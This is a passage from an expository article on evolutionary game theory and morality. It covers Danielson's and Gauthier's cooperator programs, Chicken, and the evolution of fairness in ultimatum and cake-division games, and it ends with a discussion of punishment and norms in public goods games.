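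Suppose that each type's share grows or shrinks every generation in proportion to its average score. Starting from the equal mix, defectors fall below 5% of the population in six generations, when the naive make up 0.4%. With conditional cooperators in place of the reciprocal ones, defectors take eight generations to fall below 5%, and the naive still make up 18%. So Danielson was right that tolerating the naive helps defectors, but in this example it delays their fall below 5% by only two generations.

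His reply has more force once the defectors are gone. Conditional and unconditional cooperators then score the same, so unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance, much as Hourigan and Eck's "dumb cooperators" did in the repeated game. A rare defector earns 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each of the others, so it outscores the cooperators when more than half the population cooperates unconditionally. The risk is greater if reading another program lowers a player's score at all, because selection then favours unconditional cooperators, who don't need to read. Danielson's book has a chapter on information and its costs. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this for as long as they are common, because an unconditional cooperator earns nothing from them.

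Philipps grants that the argument is serious, because people argue this way in politics and law. He objects to what it recommends when the rabbits are replaced by people. For example, it would recommend getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He thinks a state that considered itself bound by such reasoning would have given up as a moral entity, and he concludes that Danielson's attempt to derive morality from rationality fails.

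How bad the policy looks depends partly on what happens to the naive. The arithmetic is the same whether they die childless or notice that others are doing better and copy them. Philipps mentions a case closer to copying, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century defence of usury, which compares usurers to pikes among carp, shaking people out of their sluggishness. Learning from a bad bargain is clearly better than being wiped out. But the naive still lose while the reciprocal cooperators gain, and protecting the population this way doesn't show that it is fair. Learning also wouldn't help anyone who has no way to make their help conditional.

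### When two reciprocal cooperators meet

The table assumes that reciprocal cooperators cooperate with each other, but their rule does not obviously allow it. Each will cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. Neither can safely commit itself first, because the other exploits any player that is sure to cooperate. Two conditional cooperators don't have this problem, because either can go first and the other will follow.

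If the stand-off ends in mutual defection, reciprocal cooperators earn 1 from each other instead of 2. Their average in the equal mix drops to 1.75, the same as the conditional cooperators'. A population of only reciprocal cooperators then does no better than a population of defectors. Danielson's improvement on Gauthier therefore depends on solving this problem.

His remedy was a matching rule, under which a player cooperates with another that follows the same principle. Philipps proposes a broader version as a default. Two players who follow the same rule cooperate whenever that rule doesn't settle what they should do. He calls this "birds of a feather" and admits that it is morally ambiguous, since professions and even crooks practise this kind of solidarity. He had first considered Kant's categorical imperative, but found it hard to formalise. If it only demands consistency, two prisoners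 who both confess satisfy it, even though they spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

The simplest way to program a matching rule is to compare the text of the two programs. That works for exact copies, but robots that implement the same principle in different code will fail to match. The rule also doesn't specify how a player should treat those who don't match, and the "handshake" strategies in the repeated game showed how easily recognition among copies can be combined with hostility to outsiders. Andrew Critch has since studied mathematically what happens when automata can model one another, and researchers have tried similar games with language models that read each other's code.

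Philipps also doubts that exploiting the naive is the more rational policy. A readiness to exploit gives others good reason for distrust, and a player might do better by passing up some chances to exploit them and earning their trust. Philipps cites the sociologist Max Weber's account of American department stores, which sold goods at a fixed price, the lowest feasible. Customers could rely on the price, and nobody lost time haggling. Weber traced this very profitable practice to religious and moral motives.

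### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. The payoffs have the same order as in the snowdrift game, and mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Danielson insisted that Chicken is as important for morality as the prisoner's dilemma, and Philipps agrees.

Philipps gives a more useful example than that of the drivers, taken from the political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward. Two Dutch farmers have fields behind the same dike, and a storm is coming. As with the snowdrift, one of them can do the work alone, though it takes a lot of time, but if neither does it, the sea floods both farms.

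Conditional cooperation works badly here. The following scores use 3, 2, 1 and 0 in both games, but the 1 and the 0 are swapped in Chicken. The "bully" defects against cooperators and gives in to defectors.

| Player and game | against unconditional cooperator | against unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator**, prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 |
| **Bully**, prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 |
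| **Conditional cooperator**, Chicken | 2 | 0 |
| **Bully**, Chicken | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a bully gains a point against cooperators and loses one against defectors. In Chicken, it gains a point against both. Refusing to give way to a defector protects a player in the prisoner's dilemma but causes a crash in Chicken.

Transparency also works differently in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a robot benefits when others can read in its code that it will return their cooperation, because this makes its promise believable. Readable code helps a robot in Chicken by making its threat never to swerve believable, so an unconditional defector takes 3 points from any bully that reads its program. Philipps accordingly treats promises as the natural way to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and threats as the natural way in Chicken.

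Even the principled player is less attractive in Chicken. Philipps calls this player "the Righteous" and has mixed feelings about the driver he uses as an illustration, who enters a junction on a green light despite seeing another car approach from the side. Since fewer kinds of behaviour in Chicken are both moral and rational, he suggests that lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in similar situations.

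### Crossing rules on paper

Philipps noticed that the players in this dispute are related in a way that a genetic algorithm could exploit. The two simplest rules are C, always cooperate, and D, always defect. Lifting a rule one level means rewriting it as a list of replies to the rules on the level below. The first letter is the reply to a cooperator and the second is the reply to a defector, so C becomes CC and D becomes DD. Cutting both in the middle and swapping the ends gives CD, which is Gauthier's conditional cooperator, and DC, which is the bully.

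Both can be lifted again, which gives them four letters, one for the reply to each of the four two-letter rules. Philipps has the lifted rules treat CC and CD players as cooperators and DC and DD players as defectors. Cutting after the first letter and swapping the ends gives two new rules.

| Rule | Reply to CC | Reply to CD | Reply to DC | Reply to DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gauthier's rule, lifted** | C | C | D | D |
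| **Bully, lifted** | D | D | C | C |
| **First child** | C | D | C | C |
| **Second child** | D | C | D | D |

The second child is Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. It defects against unconditional cooperators, cooperates with Gauthier's rule and defects against the rest. The first child does the opposite in every case, and Philipps expects it to fail. The ancestry also explains why the reciprocal cooperator looks a little like a bully. A more sophisticated bully for Chicken, which gives way only to players that will not yield, has the string DCDC, one letter different from the reciprocal cooperator's DCDD.

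The derivation depends on where Philipps makes the cut. A cut after the second letter gives back unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, and a cut after the third gives two other rules, CCDC and DDCD. Crossover can therefore produce Danielson's rule from simpler ones, but this doesn't show that the rule would spread. Philipps worked out the crosses by hand and proposed testing the offspring against one another, as Axelrod had done.

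The levels also have no upper limit. Two rules on the lowest level give four on the next, then sixteen, then 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Somebody who finds the reciprocal cooperator monstrous could write a rule on that fourth level that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Nigel Howard had earlier built a similar hierarchy for the prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once one player can respond to the other's conditional rule. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Howard's hierarchy gives the players no basis for choosing a level or deciding which of them should imitate the other. Philipps suspects, but does not prove, that morality and rationality can coincide only temporarily, because a player can always move up to a level where they no longer coincide.

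Philipps thought people should choose among the offspring instead of leaving the choice to fitness. They would evaluate the new rules by moral concepts from outside the simulation and breed from the ones that pass. The chosen rules would still have to be robust enough to survive in competition. This deals with the worry that selection for points will produce greedy agents, but someone has to supply the moral standard, and the resulting rules are no evidence that points alone would have favoured morality.

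### Danielson's later models

Danielson and Gauthier invented the four players in the original dispute, and a different set might have produced a different winner. Danielson later turned to genetic programming, which breeds whole programs instead of fixed-length strings. Each program is a branching tree of instructions, and crossover swaps branches between programs. The programmer chooses the basic instructions but not how they combine, and so no longer has to write a test for whether the other player is exploitable. Danielson's chapter on this work appeared in *Modeling Rationality, Morality, and Evolution* (1998), to which Gauthier also contributed. PhilPeople describes the collection as linking the question of whether it is rational to be moral to the evolution of cooperation.

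In *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002), the competitors differ in their preferences. The economist David Levine had argued that neither self-interest nor plain altruism explains how people behave in experiments on bargaining and public goods, because people also respond to how altruistic the other person seems. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had shown that many such reciprocal preferences can survive evolution, but conjectured that fewer would survive if the preferences had to compete with one another. Danielson built evolutionary agent-based models to test this conjecture.

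The models confirmed that reciprocity is necessary for the best level of cooperation but does not guarantee it. Competition among the reciprocators sometimes led to a race for the "moral high ground", presumably because the player who seems most altruistic gets the best treatment from the rest, and sometimes to unstable cycles of preferences. When Danielson gave the agents explicit mechanisms for reciprocating, competition led to hierarchies in which some cooperators exploited others.

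The hierarchies complicate the dispute over the moral monster. In 1992, Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploited only players that would cooperate with anyone, and he could defend this as protection against defectors. In the later models, he found cooperators exploiting fellow cooperators, and he concluded that interaction built on reciprocity is likely to be complex, less than optimal and resistant to change.

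## The evolution of fair division in bargaining games

Researchers who wanted to know whether fairness can evolve turned to bargaining games, because players in the prisoner's dilemma have no way to agree on an unequal division. The best known bargaining game is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. They play once, usually anonymously.

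A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because refusing leaves them with nothing. A proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. In Western, industrialised societies, however, the most common offers are 40–50% of the money, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time, according to the summary in *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (2025). A review by Oosterbeek and colleagues put the average offer at 40%.

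Generous offers may be self-interested, since a proposer who offers too little risks getting nothing. Refusals are harder to explain, because a responder who turns down an offer of 20% gives up money and has no later round in which to benefit.

### How easy riders undermine fair players

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied the evolution of fair division in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). A simplified ultimatum game shows the difficulty. Proposers can offer only 50% or 20%, and each pair plays twice, swapping roles.

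| Score of | against fair | against easy rider | against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair** (offers half, refuses 20%) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Easy rider** (offers half, accepts anything) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Greedy** (offers 20%, accepts anything) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Without easy riders, fair players outperform greedy ones when they make up more than half the population. Easy riders earn as much as fair players against anyone who offers half, but 0.2 more against a greedy player, because they accept the 20% it offers. Occasional greedy mutants are therefore enough to make easy riders increase and fair players decline. When easy riders exceed 62.5% of an otherwise fair population, a greedy newcomer averages more than 1 and invades. Once greedy players are common, they earn 1.0 from each other, and neither of the other types can displace them.

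Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, measured how often this happens when the low offer is 10%. They started 10,000 simulated populations from random mixtures of the types, including a fourth described below. Greed took over in 71% of them, and the rest settled on a mixture of fair players and easy riders. When one birth in a thousand produced a random type, every population ended up close to pure greed.

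### Reputation

Fairness has a better chance of evolving if proposers can learn how a responder has behaved before. In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) assumed that proposers sometimes find out which offers a responder has accepted from others. In their small version of the game, players who normally make the high offer lower it, on average, when they face a responder who accepts low offers.

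If that amount is 0.1 in the example above, an easy rider receives 0.4 from a fair player instead of 0.5. The easy rider then earns 0.9 from the pair of games, while the fair player earns 1.1. As long as there are no greedy players, fair players stay 0.1 ahead of easy riders whatever the proportions of the two, so easy riders cannot spread by random drift. Fair players also need to make up only 40% of the population, instead of 50%, to outscore greedy ones. Greed remains stable once it is common, but random fluctuations now favour fairness in the long run.

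Nowak and colleagues also simulated players who could offer any share and demand any minimum. Offspring inherited both numbers with small random changes. When players had no information about past behaviour, offers and demands evolved to nearly zero. Fairness evolved when a proposer could offer the smaller of its usual share and the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, describe the mechanism as commitment. A responder always gives something up by refusing an offer, but being known to refuse low offers brings better ones. They rebuilt the model with a fixed probability that a proposer knows the responder's minimum, and average demands rose with that probability. However, the original model had excluded strategies whose offer and demand add up to more than the whole sum. Without that restriction, perfect information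 gives responders the advantage, and their demands can rise above one half. Reputation can therefore explain why people refuse low offers, but not why they split the sum evenly. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that proposers are better placed than responders to commit themselves, which would keep demands below half.

### Chance under weak selection

In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), Rand, Tarnita and colleagues left reputation out of their model. Each of their 100 simulated players had an offer and a minimum demand, and played everyone else as both proposer and responder. At each step one player died at random and another reproduced, with higher scorers more likely to reproduce. With a small probability, the newcomer received a random offer and demand instead of its parent's. The researchers varied how strongly scores affected reproduction and ran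 each simulation for 100 million steps.

When selection was strong, offers and demands fell close to zero. When it was weaker, the average offer exceeded the average demand and both were well above zero. Over a range of settings, the averages matched those from human experiments, with offers of 30–50% and demands of 20–35%.

Refusing an offer can help a player in this model because it hurts the other player more. If one player offers and demands 0.4 and another offers and demands 0.2, the first player's offer succeeds, so it keeps 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. The second player's offer fails, so neither gets anything from it, and the first player finishes 0.2 ahead.

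The same reasoning gives the best level of demand when mutations are rare, so that at most two strategies compete at a time. Consider a player who offers and demands x against opponents whose own single number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It beats every opponent below x by 1 − 2x. Against an opponent at y, above x, only the opponent's offer succeeds, and the player's lead is 2y − 1, which is negative if y is below one half. Averaged over all opponents, the lead is

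x(1 − 2x) + (x − x²) = 2x − 3x²,

which is largest at x = 1/3. Rand and colleagues found that 1/3 remains best when offers and demands can differ. With more mutation, many strategies are present at once, and it pays to offer more than one demands. In a population of 100 with a 3% mutation rate and very weak selection, their formula gives an offer of 40% and a demand of 20% as the most common strategy.

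They tested two implications of the model on 140 people recruited online, who divided $0.40. Participants who found it harder to tell who was successful in their daily lives both offered and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions were unreliable offered more but did not demand more. Both results fit the model, but each relies on a single survey question as a proxy for the conditions under which a person's habits formed.

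Akdeniz and van Veelen object that the high averages come mostly from the way the simulation introduces mutants. Mutants' offers and demands are random numbers between 0 and 1, which average one half, while selection pushes offers and demands towards zero. Weaker selection lets mutation pull them back up, so a researcher can get any average between zero and one half by adjusting the strength of selection. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited each mutation to a change of at most 0.1, average offers and demands dropped considerably, and selection had to be much weaker to bring them back to human levels. With selection that weak and mutation rare, nearly everyone in the population behaves alike at any given moment, and offers vary almost independently of demands. Human populations are more varied, and their offers are related to what responders will accept.

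Akdeniz and van Veelen also argue that if refusing never brings a benefit, the most common demand should be zero and higher demands should be progressively rarer. When they pooled eight sets of experiments, however, they found more people with minimum demands between 25% and 50% than below 25%. This objection is less damaging than the one about mutation. Rand and colleagues had reported that the most common strategy in their simulations demanded more than zero when selection was not too strong, and the calculation above shows how refusing can give a player a relative advantage.

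In *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015) modelled proposers and responders as separate species on a grid. They also found that weaker selection favours fair strategies. When selection was strong, playing with neighbours helped fairness more than playing with random partners.

### Spite

The fourth type in Forber and Smead's simulations makes low offers and refuses them, so it earns nothing when it plays against its own type. Forber and Smead call it spiteful because it keeps the other player's score as low as possible, often lowering its own score too. Many earlier analyses had left it out because selection eliminates it when players meet at random.

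That changes if players meet other types more often than chance would predict. Return to the example with a low offer of 20%, and suppose that a fraction r of each player's encounters must be with a different type. In a greedy population with a few spiteful newcomers, a greedy player earns 1.0 in its ordinary encounters and 0.2 in the others, because the spiteful player refuses its offer. A spiteful player earns 0.8 from every greedy player it meets. It does better when

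0.8 > (1 − r) × 1.0 + r × 0.2,

or r > 1/4. With a low offer of 10%, the threshold is 1/9.

Spiteful players eliminate the greedy players, but they cannot gain the same advantage over players who offer half, because a responder who refuses an even split loses as much as the proposer. Easy riders can therefore coexist with spiteful players. The results below are for a low offer of 10%.

| Share of encounters forced to be with another type | Populations ending in greed | Average share of fair offers | Average share of fair offers, with mutation |
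|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 34% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 61% | 47% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 44% | 27% |

With mutation and a forced share of 0.15, every population settled near 54% spiteful players and 46% easy riders. Like human groups, this population produces both fair offers and refusals of unfair ones, but the easy riders make all the fair offers and the spiteful players do all the refusing.

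Forber and Smead mention small groups as one source of the necessary encounters. Players cannot meet themselves, so encounters in a group of N are biased towards other types by 1/(N − 1). Group size alone would therefore produce this result only in groups of fewer than ten, where the bias exceeds 1/9. Encounters between hostile groups might produce a stronger bias, but Forber and Smead did not model how such a bias would arise or change.

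### Dividing a cake

In Skyrms's main example, two people in the same position each demand a share of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything.

Suppose the only possible demands are one third, one half and two thirds. Modest players always get their third. Fair players get half unless they meet a greedy player, and greedy players get two thirds from modest players and nothing from anyone else. If x is the share of modest players and z the share of greedy ones, the averages are

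modest: 1/3

fair: (1 − z)/2

greedy: 2x/3.

A population of fair players is stable, since anyone who demands more gets nothing and anyone who demands less gets less. An even mixture of modest and greedy players is also stable, because everyone in it averages one third of the cake while a fair newcomer averages only one quarter. This mixture wastes a third of the cake. Numerical solutions of the replicator equation show that roughly 72% of all possible starting mixtures lead to equal division and 28% to the wasteful mixture.

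Skyrms found that equal division becomes far more likely if players tend to meet their own type. With a correlation of 0.2, a fifth of each player's encounters are with its own type and the rest are random. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) confirmed with their own simulation that the wasteful mixture virtually disappears at this correlation.

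When a fifth of each player's encounters are reserved for its own kind and the rest are random, greedy players waste more encounters on each other, which leaves the mixture with 62.5% modest players. A rare fair player gets half the cake in the reserved fifth of its encounters and in the random ones with modest players, which make up another 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%. Its average is therefore 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, just above the one third that everyone else earns. It would do better than the others at any correlation above 1/6.

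### Is the correlation justified?

D'Arms and colleagues asked why players should tend to meet others who use the same strategy. Skyrms had suggested that relatives tend to stay near one another. That explanation makes sense if players inherit their strategies, but Skyrms also wanted the model to cover cultural change and people who choose their strategies deliberately. If people could choose whom they met, greedy people would avoid one another and modest people would have no reason to care.

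The modest and greedy players in the mixture always average 0.33, so a rare fair player can spread only if it earns more than that.

| Pattern of encounters (strength 0.2) | Average of a rare fair player |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 |
| Every type meets its own kind more often | 0.35 |
| Only fair players meet their own kind more often | 0.30 |
| Fair players seek out their own kind, greedy players avoid theirs | 0.25 |

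D'Arms and colleagues ran simulations of the last two patterns. The wasteful mixture reappeared when only fair players sought out their own kind. About 67% more starting populations evolved into it when greedy players also avoided each other, and another 13% more when being selective reduced players' payoffs. D'Arms and colleagues concluded that Skyrms's result depends on details that he had called unimportant.

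The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander replied in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* with a model in which players divide money with their neighbours. In such spatial models, correlation can develop without being assumed, because players who copy their neighbours come to resemble them. For example, if everyone has eight neighbours, a fair player surrounded by fair players earns 8 × ½ = 4, while players in the wasteful mixture average 8 × ⅓ ≈ 2.67. Players at the edge of a fair cluster will therefore often have a fair neighbour worth copying.

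This answer works well where people mostly deal with and learn from their neighbors. It works less well where they can choose their partners, since a greedy player on a fixed grid cannot seek out modest ones. Skyrms also reported that equal division does better when players can choose among more finely graded demands, an effect that does not depend on correlation.

Fairness also evolves under opposite patterns of encounters in the two games. Meeting one's own kind promotes equal division of the cake but barely promotes fairness in the ultimatum game, where greedy players earn as much from each other as fair players do. In Forber and Smead's simulations, between 71% and 73% of populations still ended up greedy when up to 30% of encounters were with the same type. Fairness through spite requires players to meet their own kind less often, which helps greedy players in the cake game. Explaining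 human fairness in both games with these mechanisms therefore requires specifying which pattern of encounters applied to each kind of bargaining.

### The same refusals from different motives

These models explain a pattern of offers, demands and refusals. Reputation, chance and spite can all produce something like it, so the pattern alone does not show which of them was at work or what the players were trying to achieve. Experiments on people point to the same problem. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) reports two large experiments on how people who refuse low offers divide money when the recipient has no say. These people fell into two distinct groups, one that divided the money fairly and one that was spiteful.

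Forber and Smead count a fair player's refusal as punishment because it gives proposers a reason to offer half in a population where half is the norm. Spiteful players' refusals do not enforce such a norm, because spiteful players commonly make low offers themselves. D'Arms and colleagues doubted that a tendency to demand half a cake amounts to a concept of justice, which is a separate question from whether the tendency can evolve.

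## The evolution of punishment in public goods games

A responder who refuses a low offer punishes one proposer. In a larger group, it is less clear why anyone would punish a free rider, because everyone benefits if the free rider starts contributing, but only the punisher gives up some payoff to make that happen. Researchers study this problem in the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to more than two players.

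Each of five players can put one unit into a common pot. The pot triples, and all five share it equally, including those who put nothing in. If everyone contributes, each gets 3 units back and ends up 2 units better off than if nobody had contributed. But each contributed unit becomes 3 units split five ways, so its contributor gets back only 0.6. A player therefore gains 0.4 by withholding the unit, whatever the others do. The same dilemma arises whenever the multiplier is above 1 but below the number of players.

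Tit for Tat works poorly in public goods games. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) point out in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* that a player can retaliate only by withholding its next contribution, which also hurts everyone who contributed. A fine can instead target the defector alone.

### Who pays for the fines

A player gains 0.4 by withholding, so any fine above 0.4 makes contributing the better choice. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (*Via Freedom to Coercion*, 2007) used a fine of 1, and the player who imposes it loses 0.3. Suppose a group contains two punishers, who contribute and fine every defector, two cooperators, who contribute but never fine anyone, and one defector. The pot of 4 triples to 12, and each player receives 2.4.

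| Player | Share of the pot | Contribution | Cost of fines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Punisher** | 2.4 | −1 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| **Cooperator** | 2.4 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| **Defector** | 2.4 | 0 | −2 | 0.4 |

The defector would have earned 2 by contributing, so the fines make contributing the better choice. But the cooperators, who left the fining to others, earn 0.3 more than the punishers. They are "second-order free riders": they contribute to the public good but not to its enforcement. If players copy whoever earns the most, cooperators replace punishers, and defection becomes profitable again. Henrich and Boyd (2001) therefore describe punishment as itself a public good. Fining those who fail to punish only moves the problem up a level, because imposing those fines also reduces a player's payoff.

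Without fines, a contributor earns 1 less than a defector in the same group, however many defectors there are. A punisher, by contrast, earns 0.3 less than a cooperator for each defector present, so the gap shrinks as defectors become rare and disappears when there are none. A fairly weak force can therefore keep punishers common when defectors are rare, but this doesn't explain how punishers become common in the first place.

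### Selection between groups

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson used this property in a 2003 simulation. Their population consisted of many groups of unconditional cooperators, defectors and punishers. Players copied more successful people and sometimes moved between groups, and more cooperative groups tended to replace less cooperative ones. Unconditional cooperators lose ground to defectors inside every mixed group, so they survive only if competition between groups is strong. Competition can be much weaker when punishers are common, because punishing then barely lowers their payoffs. Punishment therefore allowed cooperation to survive in larger groups than it could with competition between groups alone. Alex Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 11* rebuilds the simulation step by step, with code.

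Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, replaced fines with ostracism, which they considered more realistic for hunter-gatherer bands with little property to confiscate. They simulated twenty groups, each starting with twenty members. Working reduced a member's payoff by 0.1 and produced 0.2 for the group to share, and expelling a shirker reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.1. An expelled member lived alone, losing 0.1 per period, until another group had room.

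The selfish agents in this model adjust to their surroundings, working just enough to balance the effort saved by shirking against the risk of expulsion. For example, in a group of twenty, a selfish agent who expects to lose 0.3 if expelled stops shirking altogether only when at least 70% of the group are "reciprocators", the model's name for punishers.

Every simulation began with selfish agents only, and one birth in a hundred produced a different type. Over the long run, the population averaged 37.2% reciprocators, 24.6% cooperators and 38.2% selfish agents, and members shirked only 11.1% of the time. About 10% of the selfish agents were living in exile at any moment, compared with less than 0.5% of the reciprocators and less than 0.5% of the cooperators.

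Bowles and Gintis traced one group from its founding in period 320. Reciprocators soon drove out the selfish members, and cooperators began to displace the reciprocators around period 330. By period 340 hardly anyone was left to punish, so the few remaining selfish members shirked freely and multiplied. The group shrank and broke up in period 390. In their equations, an isolated group is stable only when everyone is selfish. Cooperation lasts in the population because groups that still have reciprocators grow and send out migrants.

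Reciprocators rarely became established when groups averaged more than about 120 members. Having relatives in the same group also reduced shirking, which rose from 11% to 24% when the program scattered all offspring at random among the groups, although cooperation did not collapse. Bowles and Gintis concluded only that human punishment could have evolved this way. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that selection between groups is unnecessary because modest punishment can produce a great deal of cooperation without it.

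### The freedom to stay out

Another solution lets people decline to play. In the 2002 model, where nobody can identify or punish anyone, "loners" collect a fixed income of 1, which is more than they would earn playing among defectors but less than they would earn among contributors.

When most people are loners, the few who volunteer play in small groups, where the dilemma can disappear. With a multiplier of 3, a contributor in a pair gets back 1.5 for each unit contributed, so contributing yields a net gain. A contributor breaks even in a group of three and loses in a group of four or five. Cooperation therefore spreads among loners, groups grow, and then defectors spread. Once defectors are common, staying out is the best choice again.

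At every point in this cycle, a defector still earns more than the cooperators in its own group. Hauert and colleagues show with an example that cooperators can still earn more on average. In their example, there are two groups of ten and the multiplier is 5. The first group has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The second has two cooperators, who earn 0, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in both groups, but across the two groups cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6, because most cooperators are in the first group, where everyone earns more.

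Volunteering prevents permanent defection, but in the basic model it doesn't make anyone richer. Over a full cycle, every type averages exactly the loner's income, which is what they would earn without the public goods game.

The 2007 model added punishers to this cycle. The program drew groups of five from a population of 100. New strategies appeared so rarely that the population nearly always consisted of a single type. The table gives the percentage of time the population spent near each type.

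| Version of the game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, fines for defectors | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Voluntary, no fines | – | 39 | 13 | 48 |
| Voluntary, fines for defectors | 72 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Voluntary, equal fines for defectors and loners | 40 | 24 | 8 | 28 |

The payoffs explain why the first and third rows differ. In the compulsory game, a lone punisher among four defectors gets 0.6 from the pot, pays 1 to contribute and 1.2 to fine everyone, and ends at −1.6, so punishers cannot spread when they are rare. In the voluntary game, loners first replace the defectors, because a loner earns 1 and a defector among defectors earns nothing. If two punishers then meet among loners, they have nobody to fine and earn 2 each, so punishers spread.

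Once punishers have taken over, a lone defector facing four of them gets 2.4 from the pot, pays fines of 4 and also ends at −1.6. Defectors can return only after cooperators have spread by neutral drift, and a single cooperator takes over this way with a probability of 1/100. Punishers can be displaced in the same way in the compulsory game, but it has no loners to restart the cycle afterwards.

Fining cooperators for failing to punish made surprisingly little difference, because punishers, cooperators and defectors were rarely present together. Fining loners, however, reduced cooperation. The results are therefore discouraging for problems that nobody can opt out of, and Hauert and colleagues give protecting the climate as an example.

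### When anyone can punish anyone

In all these models, contributors can punish defectors, but defectors and loners cannot punish contributors. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removes this restriction. A player can contribute, defect or stay out, and separately decides whether to punish each of the three behaviours. That makes 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies, compared with the usual four.

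Averaged over 100,000 random settings of the payoffs, cooperation was 34% without punishment and rose to 87% when only contributors could punish and only defectors could be punished. When all 24 strategies were allowed, it fell back to 34%. Strategies that punished contributors were then about as common as those that punished defectors (40% and 41% of the population).

Fines protect whichever type is already common. In the 2007 model, for example, two contributors among three loners who don't fine them earn 2 each and begin to spread. If all three loners fine them, each contributor ends with −1 and each loner with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Defectors can hold off loners in the same way. The old cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners resumes, except that every type now uses fines. Everyone would gain if all agreed to stop fining, but whoever stopped alone would be open to invasion.

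Rand and Nowak found strong selection for loners who punish contributors, though they acknowledge that it may seem odd for loners to punish people whose project they declined to join. The result depends on this behaviour, because selection can favour cooperation again if defectors can punish contributors but loners cannot. In the compulsory game, however, defectors who punish contributors were always the most common type when the full set of strategies was available.

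*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) also allowed every strategy and let players coordinate their punishment. Coordinated punishment of defectors evolved, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited how long it lasted. A model that links traits can hide how hard it is to sustain punishment. In *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators* (Battu, 2021), punishment evolves and keeps contributions high when the penalties are large enough. But a single inherited number sets both how readily an agent contributes and how readily it punishes, so a generous contributor who never punishes, the type that undermines punishers in other models, has little chance to appear.

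### "Or anything else"

Boyd and Richerson had identified a more general problem in their 1992 article *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. If people punish everyone who breaks a rule, and also anyone who fails to punish, then following the rule is each person's best choice once it is common, whether or not the rule is useful.

Suppose five farmers have a custom of each burning one sack of grain at harvest, which helps nobody. If a farmer refuses, each farmer who keeps the custom destroys one of the refuser's sacks, which takes time and effort worth 0.3 sacks. The table shows each farmer's loss in sacks when some stop both burning and enforcing.

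| Farmers who refuse | Loss of each refuser | Loss of each enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

All five would be better off without the custom, but a farmer who abandons it alone loses 4 sacks instead of 1. If three abandon it together, they still do slightly worse than the two who keep enforcing it. Refusers do better than enforcers only if at least four refuse together. Because the size of the fines matters here rather than the purpose of the rule, four enforcers could equally enforce a contribution to a dike, or any other demand that costs less than 4 sacks.

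A farmer might burn the grain but save 0.3 sacks by not punishing someone who refuses. If the custom also requires punishing those who don't punish, the three remaining enforcers destroy three of that farmer's sacks. But when nobody refuses, nobody can tell who would have punished, so the willingness to punish can drift away unnoticed under both harmful and useful customs.

*Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment can stabilise. It relies on competition between groups to favour the useful norms, through migration or the imitation of prestigious groups as well as through war. If the farmers' neighbours burn nothing, they are one sack per head richer every year, so such competition could favour their norms. But competition can only select among norms that already exist in different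 groups. In the model of *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because their evolution depends on whether following the norm lowers the individual's payoff, not on whether it helps the group. Stability under punishment is therefore weak evidence that a norm is a moral one.

### What people do

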